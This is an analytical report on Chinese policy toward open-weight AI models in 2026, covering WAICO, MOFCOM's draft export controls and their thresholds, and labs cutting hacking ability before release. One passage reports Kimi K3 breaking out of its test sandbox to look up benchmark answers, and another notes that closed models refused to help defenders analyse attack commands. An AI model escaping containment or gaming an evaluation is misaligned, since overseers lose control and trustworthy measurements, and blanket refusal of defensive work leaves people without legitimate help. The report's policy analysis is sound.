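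China's standards bodies have done more detailed work, mostly on licences and hosting platforms. The research firm China Policy describes a voluntary national standard, in force since March 2025, that sets out how open-source licences are structured and when two licences are compatible. This helps companies and government offices tell whether they may legally combine or buy open-source products. A second standard, still under review when China Policy wrote, covers technical requirements for platforms that host open-source models. Its drafters include a government electronics standards institute, the OpenAtom foundation, Alibaba Cloud and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

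Neither standard would define when a model is too capable to publish. A platform standard could eventually require Chinese hosting sites to check what developers upload, but it would not bind Hugging Face, which is American. The risk-grading standard that TC260 began planning in 2025 could matter more.

### WAICO and what China can offer its members

On the eve of the conference, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai that it had proposed the year before. Cheung and Wang report that 29 countries signed as founding members and that its stated aim is to close the "intelligence gap" for developing countries. The NDRC does not mention WAICO in its action plan, but Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) treats the plan as WAICO's to-do list.

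Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up about a decade earlier. In both cases Beijing created an institution for developing countries before Washington offered an alternative. The bank had money to lend and borrowers had to negotiate each loan, whereas WAICO mainly offers access to models that its members can already download. Singapore's national AI programme has built a model on Alibaba's Qwen, and outside developers have published more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen on Hugging Face. An official at the industry ministry put total downloads of Chinese open models at over 10 billion, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). Download counts usually include repeat downloads by the same user or server, so the number of users is far smaller.

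Open models also suit China because its companies are short of chips, so Beijing could not easily run powerful models for dozens of other countries. If it gives away the weights, each country finds its own hardware. China's open models are cheaper to use than the leading American models, which is much of their appeal in developing countries, according to NPR's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026).

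The case for open weights grew stronger in June, when the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on Fable. A ministry that had built a service on Fable would have suddenly lost it, but a similar order from Washington or Beijing could not have shut down a service built on downloaded Qwen weights. Beijing gives up the power to cut off its partners when Chinese companies publish weights, although Chinese scholars expect it to gain influence through the technical standards that come with the models.

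Xi's own promises to developing countries were smaller. He offered 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years, AI application centres with six regional organisations, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system called MAZU. None of these is a language model. Ke Jixin, a vice-minister of industry, came closer to offering one when he said at the conference that China would provide "open-source, high-performance large models to the world", according to the Shanghai government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). He did not say that these would include China's strongest models.

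Beijing could probably keep that promise while withholding a few models. Most developing countries lack the servers to run a model the size of Kimi K3, and smaller models serve them better in schools, clinics and offices. A model that automated AI research would be even less useful to a country without thousands of chips for experiments. Withholding it would weaken China's moral advantage, since Xi presents AI as something no single country should monopolise, but few WAICO members would lose a tool they could have used.

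### What Reuters reported

The Reuters account, which appeared on 8 July as The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, rests on three people familiar with the talks, none of whom had permission to speak to the press. They said that MOFCOM had led meetings with technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, over the previous month. Moonshot and DeepSeek were not among the companies named. The sources did not all describe the same things:

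| Subject of the talks | Who described it | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones | Three people | How a restriction would work |
| Applying limits to open models as well as closed ones | Two people | The scope, which might include only future models |
| Making leaks or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law | One person | Whether officials would adopt it |
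| Limiting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups | One person | Whether officials would adopt it |

Reuters could not establish whether or when any restrictions would take effect. MOFCOM, the NDRC and the three companies did not respond to its questions.

Two of the sources said that the authorities were deeply worried about Mythos, which can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and feared that Washington might use it against China. Reuters also described the talks as one of several steps to keep AI technology in China. In April the NDRC ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China. In June the authorities tightened control over overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data. During the year they also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws.

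These worries do not all lead to the same policy. Harsher penalties might deter thieves from stealing a closed model, but anyone can download a model whose weights are on Hugging Face. If officials wanted to limit overseas access to open-weight models, they would in practice have to stop companies from publishing them, because a developer cannot offer a file to the whole Chinese public and expect it to stay in China.

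Later reports support the main claim. On 25 July, Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) described regulators, led by MOFCOM, consulting AI and chip companies on tighter export controls and discussing how to stop foreign factories from making chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba or ByteDance. The Financial Times reported similar consultations on 21 July, according to a press list from the Hoover Institution (2026). The talks therefore continued after Xi's speech, and in October the ministry published draft export controls on advanced models.

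Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) attributes the meetings to Beijing wanting the ability to decide who could use dangerous models, as the American government was already doing with its companies. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment made a similar point in The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. He said China would have to accept that some models will eventually become dangerous, and that it now faced the choice Washington had faced in the preceding months.

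### Did the talks mean that open releases would end?

Webster was more cautious in Transpacifica the day after the Reuters report. He thought such meetings would make sense as a first step towards limiting open releases, but found the report "not at all conclusive". The government already had the power to stop companies from publishing weights. Since it had not used that power, he inferred that officials were not yet worried enough to do so.

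He also said that a limit on open models could mean that companies have to withhold their most advanced versions, or that they train a model to be less capable in some areas before publishing it. He suggested watching for laboratories that had always published their best model and then released one only as a closed service, and for open models with limits that the government had required. Both signs are hard to interpret. Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max in November, which looks like the first sign, but it had withheld its best models before for business reasons. When Moonshot cut cybersecurity data from the training of K3.1 Pro, it could have been following an instruction, anticipating a rule or acting on its own judgment.

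Uren (2026) made the opposite forecast in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. He suspected that the "golden age" of powerful open releases was ending because the American and Chinese governments were both moving against them. He argued that open models were only months behind the closed ones that had just hacked Hugging Face, that anyone can quickly remove an open model's safeguards, and that a Chinese government so attached to control would not tolerate this for long. Uren still opposed an American ban on Chinese models, partly because Hugging Face had used one to investigate the attack. The leading closed models refused to analyse the attackers' commands because they could not tell a defender from a hacker, so the company ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours work that would normally take days.

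Moonshot published Kimi K3 three days after Uren's article, and Zhipu and Alibaba released stronger models in August. His forecast was premature, though the October draft shows he was right about the direction of policy in Beijing.

By mid-August Webster had suggested that a cyberattack on Chinese systems, or a demonstration that a model could help make a pathogen, could change officials' minds and lead to controls. But they might respond to a biological danger by requiring developers to remove the relevant material from training data, without banning open weights. He doubts that officials fear dissidents using open models, because the police can already trace people who try to reach a large audience online in China.

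Several Chinese experts also told Webster that being behind has an advantage. If the best Chinese models are about six months behind the American ones, American companies will probably encounter new dangers first, and Beijing will have time to block a release or demand changes. This lag is useful when a danger becomes public, as the attack on Hugging Face did. It helps less with automated AI research, because an American company could use such a system internally for months and disclose little about it. Chinese officials would also have trouble seeing the main effect, faster progress inside that company, until better models appeared.

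### The scholars' tiers

Reuters suggested that a May roundtable of legal experts on open-source AI might show what the restrictions would look like. The Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court held the roundtable and published a summary in an official journal. There Chen Bing proposed his three tiers, the clearest version of what Cheung and Wang call tiered governance. Basic technology would require a simple filing, while frontier technology would face a security assessment and export controls. Developers would keep core technology private or open it only within a strictly controlled scope.

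According to Reuters' summary of the roundtable, models in the strictest category might be "restricted to domestic use". Chinese companies and agencies could then still use a model that foreigners could not legally obtain. The model would be hard to keep in the country because each additional user would have a copy that could leak, which may be why officials discussed harsher penalties for leaks at about the same time.

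Other participants saw value in open weights as well as danger. Gu Lingyun of Peking University worried that once people modified and shared a model's files, neither the developer nor the regulator could trace them. But he also called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". The law professor Zhang Huibin and his co-author Xu Lei develop that idea in their June 2026 paper, *From Open-Source Code to Open Weights*. They argue that a Chinese ministry that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the system and may lose access. A domestic closed model solves the first two problems, but its owner could still switch it off. If the ministry has the weights, it can run the model offline on classified material.

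This is a good argument for giving the Chinese state copies of the weights, but not for giving them to everyone. A company could hand its strongest model to the army and the central bank under a private agreement and publish nothing. Zhang and Xu also argue that outside developers help make up for China's lack of computing power, and that argument does depend on wider release.

Huang Li's negative list, which came from work supported by a major state research grant, would bar the release of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Taken literally, the condition on vulnerabilities would already cover several published models. American and British government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop cyberattacks, and GLM-5.2 also did well in the American tests of cyberattack ability.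 A workable list would need to bar only models that can find vulnerabilities above a stated level of difficulty.

By late July the idea of tiers had spread beyond law journals, and Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining it to a general audience. Cheung and Wang cite a copy dated 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. The account does not make policy, but CCTV would be unlikely to promote an approach that the leadership had rejected. Officials had already used similar language at the Shanghai conference. In a plan on AI ethics released under the industry ministry's guidance, they asked countries to adopt "categorized and tiered" risk prevention, as Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reports. The plan is about ethical risks, and Xinhua's summary does not mention publishing weights.

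As Cheung and Wang and Reuters describe them, none of these proposals mentions automated AI research. Huang's list would cover a model capable of such research, but only indirectly, because a system that can write and test complex software would probably also be good at finding flaws in other people's software. Under Chen's categories, officials could classify the model as frontier technology and let the developer publish it after a security assessment, or classify it as core technology and keep it in China. The choice would depend on whether they saw the ability to build better AI as a national security matter in itself, and Chen's proposal, as reported, leaves that judgment to them.

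## The October 2026 draft export controls on advanced models

On 16 October 2026, in Announcement No. 48, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, which include the weights of China's largest models.

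China has had the catalogue since 2001. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) reports that Beijing added algorithms to it in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American assets. According to ChinaTalk, most additions since then have covered rare earths, magnets and battery materials, which China dominates and can use as leverage. China does not dominate AI models, so the ministries needed other reasons to list them.

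In a question-and-answer published the same day, MOFCOM said that the revision was meant to prevent the loss of control and improper spread of technology, and that it was routine and not aimed at any country. But 聯合新聞網, a Taiwanese news site, presented the draft as retaliation for American chip controls. ChinaTalk thinks that the entries on frontier models mainly protect intellectual property, while those on training data and hacking mainly protect the state. Xi linked the two aims in a 2020 speech, saying that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

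### The draft and the registration duty

The ministries asked for comments on the proposed additions by 15 November. The proposed bans and licences have no legal force until the ministries adopt a final catalogue. However, a temporary registration duty took effect on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Anyone exporting a technology on the proposed list must first register the export on MOFCOM's website, and exports that had already begun must be registered too.

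A company must register if it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, authorises its use abroad, or lets a foreign owner take control of it. MOFCOM can add other cases. ChinaTalk links the rule on foreign control to Manus, the start-up whose sale to Meta the NDRC reversed in April. Under the rule, officials could stop a similar deal through export control law without relying on an investment review.

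Exporters use the form to report the recipient, destination, purpose and estimated value of the export, according to Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026). A laboratory that publishes weights cannot know most of this. ChinaTalk also found a field for exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open releases. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such an interim duty, and thinks Beijing wants better information before it decides what to license.

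The catalogue was still a draft in mid-November 2026 and probably in early December. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary published on 17 November, said that the consultation had ended but still called the changes proposals. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a law firm note published on 3 December, also described a proposal, though the firm seems to have written the note before comments closed.

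### Three tests for a restricted model

The draft would restrict exports of a large model's core technology if the model was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten at the time of export. Core technology includes the weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training and running the model faster. A detailed technical report could therefore contain restricted technology.

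Some press reports combined these tests with a condition about training data, as if the controls covered only models that were both large and trained on "important data". In Chinese law, important data is information whose leak or misuse could harm national security, the economy or the public. "Core data" is a smaller and more sensitive category. If a model had to meet both conditions to be controlled, a laboratory could export a model of any size as long as it had trained the model only on ordinary web text.

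In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) reads the annex to the announcement differently, treating important data as a separate reason to restrict a model, with its own exceptions. A model is exempt from that restriction if the important data was legally available to the public. It is also exempt if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of its training data, the data does not substantially improve core research ability in the field concerned, the developer takes the necessary security measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its output. The firm points out that an exempt model can still be restricted because of its size, computing power or ranking.

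As drafted, the controls treat important data separately from the three tests, because the exceptions would make little sense if it were only one part of a combined test. ChinaTalk also reads the annex as restricting any model that meets one of the three tests. The American law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists important data and the three tests in one item, which may explain some of the confusion, but it does not make either depend on the other.

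The three tests would catch different models. No released Chinese model was estimated to have reached the 10^26 threshold by 20 October. The same threshold appears in a 2023 American executive order and in California's SB 53. The parameter test matters more in China because Chinese laboratories commonly use mixture-of-experts designs, in which only a small part of the model processes each piece of text.

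The parameter test covers models that the computing test misses. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token of text. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but only 104 billion are active, so training it on 15 trillion tokens (about what DeepSeek used for V3) would take roughly 9×10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the computing threshold. If all its parameters were active, the same training would take about 2.5×10^26 operations and exceed the threshold. Developers can avoid the parameter test by choosing a smaller design, and ChinaTalk warns that some may release models just under 2 trillion parameters.

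The ranking test is the hardest to predict. The ministries would rely on public evaluations by "mainstream" Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large industrial platforms, but they do not name any. The evaluations may cover overall performance, specialised abilities, usage, safety or training efficiency. ChinaTalk concludes that a model could qualify through a top-ten place on any of these measures, so a cheap and popular model could be restricted even if many others were better. If a laboratory waited a few months, its model could drop out of the top ten and no longer need a licence on that ground.

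### Applying the tests to Chinese models

Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 both meet the parameter test, but their developers published the weights before October. The proposed controls do not cover AI technology already in the public domain, so they would not apply to those weights. It is less clear how they would apply to models released or sold after 16 October.

| Model | Parameters | Meets the parameter test? | Position under the draft |
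|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | Yes | Weights public since July, so outside the controls |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B (Alibaba) | 2.4 trillion | Yes | Weights public since August, so outside the controls |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | Yes | Weights published in November, while the registration duty applied |
| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | 2.4 trillion | Yes | Weights private; Alibaba would need a licence to publish them or run them abroad |
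| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | No | Could meet the ranking test, but its weights are already public |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | 1.6 trillion | No | Could meet the ranking test, but its weights are already public |

ChinaTalk reports that Baidu's Ernie 5.0 also exceeds 2 trillion parameters, and expects the next flagships from DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Zhipu to do so too. Zhipu's delayed GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion, would be an early case.

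It is unclear whether Moonshot registered K3.1 Pro before publishing it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives model weights as an example of technology that a company must register before licensing it to foreigners. An open licence lets anyone use the weights, including foreigners, so Moonshot probably had to register.

The draft would also restrict methods for connecting, scheduling and recovering from faults in clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, if the methods meet certain thresholds. Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese AI chips without any Nvidia hardware, according to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM*. Meituan might therefore need a licence to send its training methods to a foreign partner, even though anyone can download the finished model.

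### When sharing a model counts as an export

MOFCOM says the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign customer who uses a model through an API gets its answers but not the model, so MOFCOM does not count this as an export. It also excludes apps, websites, online software and small versions of a model that run on a user's own device. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export.

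| How a foreign user gets access | Covered by the proposed controls? | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| API, app or website | No | No licence |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | No | No licence |
| Model running in the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Yes | Automatic licence available |
| Weights delivered privately to a foreign customer | Yes | Ordinary licence, unless another exception applies |
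| First public release of the weights | Yes | Automatic licence |
| Weights that are already public | No | No licence |

Alibaba offers Qwen4-Max through cloud regions in Singapore and Virginia. Under the draft, selling API access would not itself be an export, but putting the weights on servers there would be. Alibaba could probably get an automatic licence for this because it runs the servers in its own cloud. Publishing the weights would also qualify for an automatic licence, so the draft gives Alibaba little reason to prefer the closed service to an open release.

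The draft gives a laboratory a reason to prefer open release to a private sale. A company that wanted to install a restricted model on one foreign customer's computers would apparently need an ordinary licence, which officials can refuse. If it published the same weights, it could use the simplified procedure, and the customer could download them. This is an odd result for a policy meant to prevent improper spread, because public release spreads a model much further than a private sale. It makes more sense if the ministries mainly want to stop companies from quietly selling technology that China hopes to keep, and consider open source good for Chinese industry.

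The draft would therefore make private licensing less attractive as a compromise for a model that could automate AI research. Zhipu, for example, would need official permission for each foreign customer, or at least for each kind of transfer.

MOFCOM also promises extra help for technology exports among members of WAICO, but does not say whether this includes private copies of restricted models. If it does, China could offer its partners models it does not publish, which would make WAICO membership more valuable.

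### How automatic is an automatic licence?

MOFCOM's question-and-answer says that open-source release will qualify for "automatic licensing and other facilitation measures", so that companies can essentially export as soon as they file, which Global Times translates as "immediate approval upon filing". China already uses automatic licensing for some freely tradable imports and exports, mainly to monitor them. The Foreign Trade Law has long required officials to approve those applications. If the same rule applied to model weights, an automatic licence would give the government advance notice of a release but no power to refuse it.

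The procedure may not work the same way for restricted technology, which normally needs an individual review, as it does for freely traded goods. Akin notes that the ministries have not released all the details of the facilitation measures. The ministries could attach conditions to the licence, such as safety tests or the removal of dangerous training data. MOFCOM also says that export will "basically" follow filing, which leaves it some discretion.

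Under the exemption for public technology, a laboratory needs approval only until it publishes the weights, because they are then in the public domain. ChinaTalk sees this as an incentive to release models over the thresholds before the rule becomes final. The incentive is weak if the automatic licence is as easy to get as MOFCOM says. If laboratories rush to publish anyway, they probably expect the final rules to be stricter.

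### Models the ministries would prohibit

Companies could not export models in the prohibited category even with a licence. The proposed AI bans include large models trained on core data and then offered as a service. They also cover high-performance AI agents designed specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or central government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) and 聯合新聞網. The draft would also prohibit some technologies for writing malicious code.

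The automatic licence applies only to restricted technologies, according to Akin, so a laboratory could not use it to publish a prohibited model. The laboratory would have to keep the weights in China, retrain the model without the core data, or persuade the ministries that the ban did not apply. It might not be able to offer the model to foreigners through an API, because MOFCOM's exclusion for API access refers only to restricted models.

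The exemption for public technology, however, covers all the AI entries, including the prohibited ones. If someone illegally published a prohibited model, export controls would no longer apply to the copies, though the publisher could still be punished. This rule is sensible because licensing could not undo the release, but the ban would work only before the first release.

Ordinary commercial models would probably avoid these bans, because laboratories do not usually train on core data and their customers use the models for many purposes. The bans could matter more if the government supplied sensitive data to help build a model, or if the armed forces became its main user. State support could then make a later open release illegal.

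### DeepSeek and MiniMax complete registration

The interim system was in use within a week. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian, the CCTV-affiliated account, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the procedures for publishing models openly and authorising their use abroad. MiniMax confirmed the next day that it had registered "some recently released and soon to be released models" with MOFCOM, according to a Reuters report cited in 联合早报's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

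MiniMax's statement shows that a company can register a model before releasing it, and apparently before the public can test it. The registration covered both open release and licensing abroad, which supports the view that open release falls under the interim duty. The registration also suggests that officials did not want to stop ordinary releases while they considered the final rules.

The registrations are weaker evidence of how officials would treat a frontier model. According to Exame, the report did not identify the models or their destinations. None of DeepSeek's published models meets the parameter test, and the two companies may have registered partly as a precaution. Bloomberg's report in The Business Times says that the companies "won approval", but Jincheng Tongda & Neal says that registration and an export licence are different procedures. A state broadcaster also owns Yuyuan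 Tantian, and the story helped Beijing reassure foreign customers.

财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) cites unnamed people in the industry who expected the registrations to help. A securities analyst said foreign customers had hesitated because they did not know whether Chinese models complied with the rules. The founder of a start-up selling AI to businesses abroad said smaller companies had had to guess where the limits were and had been cautious. If they are right, a clear procedure could increase open releases even though it adds paperwork.

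### Releasing a 3-trillion-parameter model

Suppose that a Chinese laboratory has trained a general-purpose model with 3 trillion parameters, using 4×10^25 FLOP, and wants to publish the weights on Hugging Face. Suppose also that the ministries have adopted the catalogue as drafted. The release might go like this:

1. **Check the training data.** If the laboratory used core data, it cannot export the model. If it used important data, it has to show that one of the exceptions applies, or the model is restricted for that reason as well. Officials could dispute how the laboratory classified its data, and checking trillions of tokens could take a long time.
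2. **Check the three tests.** The model is below the computing threshold but above 2 trillion parameters, so it is restricted whatever its ranking. Officials have little discretion here, because a parameter count is easy to verify.
3. **Check what the model can do.** The laboratory has to find out whether the model also meets the entries on finding software vulnerabilities or on AI agents. An official could ask for more tests or argue that the model belongs in a prohibited category.
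4. **Apply for an automatic licence.** MOFCOM could approve it at once. It could also decide that the release does not qualify, or delay it by asking for more information. The laboratory would then need an ordinary licence.
5. **Go through an ordinary review, if required.** Under the existing regulations, MOFCOM and the science ministry have 30 working days to review an application to export restricted technology, and they may refuse it. If they agree, the exporter signs a contract and submits it for a further decision within 15 working days. An open release has no contract with a particular recipient, so the ministries would have to adapt the procedure.
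6. **Publish the weights.** They are then in the public domain and the government can no longer control who has them. It can still prevent the laboratory from publishing the next version, which would have new weights. The ministries have not said how different a fine-tuned version must be to need a new licence.

The draft's effect on open releases depends on whether officials can choose between the automatic licence and the ordinary review. If they must grant the automatic licence to every open release, they can delay the laboratory only by questioning its data or classification. If they can choose the procedure case by case, they can refuse any model above the thresholds and allow the rest.

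Before the final catalogue takes effect, the laboratory would register the release instead of applying for a licence. MOFCOM says the system is meant to help it understand demand and prevent risks, but does not describe any grounds for refusing a registration. An official worried about the model could still leave the registration incomplete or ask the laboratory to wait, and few Chinese companies would publish a model against the ministry's wishes, even if the regulation allowed it.

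### AI agents and automated research

A system that automated AI research would probably fall under the proposed entries on AI agents, which are systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. The ministries want to restrict agent technology for planning, multi-agent collaboration, tool use and strategic decision-making when it meets certain performance thresholds. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the thresholds concern the depth of the tasks an agent can carry out, its accuracy and success rate, and its ability to operate computer systems.

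An automated researcher would need most of these abilities to break a research question into experiments, write code, run it on a cluster, coordinate other agents and interpret the results. But the entries do not mention research, and a system could be very useful to a laboratory without meeting every threshold. An agent that failed on half of its longest tasks might still save researchers months of work, because they could run it many times and keep the successes.

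It is also unclear whether publishing only a model's weights would count as exporting agent technology. An agent usually consists of a model and the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A laboratory that published the model without the software might claim that it had not exported an agent. Officials could reply that the model learned to plan and use tools during training, so its weights contain the controlled technology.

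The agent entries could matter most for a research system that avoided the three tests for large models. A specialised model could have fewer than 2 trillion parameters and need less than 10^26 FLOP. If its developer had used it only internally, no outside organisation would have tested it, so it might have no public ranking at the time of export and not count as "globally leading", even if it were the best AI researcher in the world.

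Even if an automated AI researcher met the agent entries, the ministries would only restrict its export, and its developer could apply for the automatic licence they have promised for open-source AI technology. The draft would prohibit the export only of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or government, and a system for AI research in a company would not obviously qualify. As drafted, the rules would therefore treat an automated AI researcher much like any other large model and would make open release one of the easiest legal ways to send it abroad.

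MOFCOM excludes API access from the controls because customers can use the model without receiving its technology. An automated researcher could weaken that distinction, because a foreign customer could ask it to develop a better training method or a way to schedule work on a large cluster, and both kinds of technology appear in the draft. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns that the API exclusion does not cover controlled technical material that a company separately provides to its customers, but the draft leaves unclear whether this includes material that the model writes.

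MOFCOM could address these gaps by adding research automation to the catalogue. It has promised to remove technologies as they become outdated, and it can add new ones as models improve. In October it began requiring companies to register exports the same day it published the draft, before anyone had commented. It could do the same if a Chinese laboratory announced an automated researcher, but it would have to act before the laboratory published the weights.

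## Cyberattack capability: the first ability cut back before release

The October draft has no entry for research automation, but it covers the ability to break into computers, which Chinese companies have begun to limit in the models they publish. In November, Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Zhipu had reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the model's weights. These are the closest precedents for an open model that could automate AI research. According to the companies' own accounts, only two of the three tried to cut the ability, and the one cut anybody has measured was small.

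### What the three companies did

Moonshot has given the most detail. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training. The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws grew with the training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the increase to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, alongside a version trained without the cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores of two other models on the same test.

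| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | Yes, since July |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | Yes, since early November |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% | No |

The released model fails about twice as often as the uncut version, which Moonshot never published, but it keeps about five-sixths of that version's improvement over K3. Anyone who replaced K3 with K3.1 Pro in November therefore got a far better hacking tool, despite the reduction. Nobody outside the company had verified the results when The Indian Express reported them in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

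Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. DeepSeek's release rules also judge a model by what others have already made available. This standard is reasonable if the comparison is right, but Moonshot made the comparison on its own test.

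Tencent filtered material on writing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing out of Hy4's training data and limited its cybersecurity data to "defensive" content, according to The Standard's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026), a Reuters report. The report doesn't compare scores with and without the filter, so the size of the reduction is unknown. Tencent had already published the weights of an early version, as its page for *Hy4 Preview* shows. If it had not filtered the preview's training data in the same way, people who downloaded the preview would still have a model trained on the material removed from the final version.

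Zhipu, by contrast, did not cut GLM-5.3's hacking ability. It wrote in the model card that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training. With six hours per task, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of the 869 tasks on a test of exploiting flaws, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2. Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks for safety work and gave selected partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

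The model card doesn't mention the review or the warnings, but Zhipu opened a separate website for disclosing flaws. There it claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including over 1,000 of critical or high severity. Zhipu also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and, on its own service, screened risky requests and monitored the model's work.

### What the draft prohibits and what it licenses

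The October draft would ban companies from exporting AI technology that writes malicious code, adapts it to get past defences or automatically varies it to avoid detection. According to Akin, the ban applies only to technology that meets specified thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporting AI technology that helps find software flaws would require a licence if the technology met certain benchmarks. This split makes sense because defenders also need to find flaws, but few need software that changes itself to escape detection.

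A general-purpose model can both find flaws and write malicious code, so officials could put it in either category. If they treated it as flaw-discovery technology, the company could ask for the automatic licence promised for open-source releases, but if they treated it as malicious-code technology, the company could not publish it at all. Training a model only on defensive material, as Tencent says it did, would give a company a better argument for the milder category.

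The draft probably did not cause the cuts by itself. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October, a week after the ministries published the draft, and could hardly have filtered the data and retrained the model in that time. Zhipu had delayed releasing its weights two months earlier. The companies may have expected a rule like this, because the Ministry of Commerce had been consulting the industry since about June. They may also have worried about being blamed for an attack.

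In early November the NDRC said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. One of its officials said China intended to embed security measures during development, Ding and Anderson report. That approach suits filtering, which a company does before a model exists, and would let open releases continue. But Charles Li of TeamT5, a security research firm, sees the export controls as a sign that Beijing increasingly regards cyber ability as a strategic asset. If so, officials might be content for companies to publish a weaker version and keep the stronger one in China, much as Moonshot has done with its uncut model.

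### The attacks behind the concern

The American security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found in August that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. During a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Kimi K3 broke out of its isolated environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online, though it did not try to breach other companies' websites. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

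The number of victims does not measure how much a model added to what the hackers could already do. Webster argues that a dangerous user needs skill and computing power as well as a model. Anthropic's Mythos found long-hidden flaws when security experts used it with Anthropic's computing power. Webster also notes that China was already very vulnerable to American state hackers, so a stronger open model changes that only somewhat. But he says officials might see the open release of a model as capable as Mythos as a danger to critical Chinese systems. The release could also harm China's reputation if people blamed a Chinese model for a disaster, which he compares with the recriminations over Covid.

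### Training the ability back

A company that cuts an ability from a closed model can expect the cut to last, because nobody else has the weights to retrain. It can also keep a full version for people it trusts. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations for defensive work and later developed a weaker version for the public. A company that publishes weights has to give defenders and criminals the same version, and either group can train it further on the material the company left out. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) concludes that open distribution makes many standard security measures ineffective.

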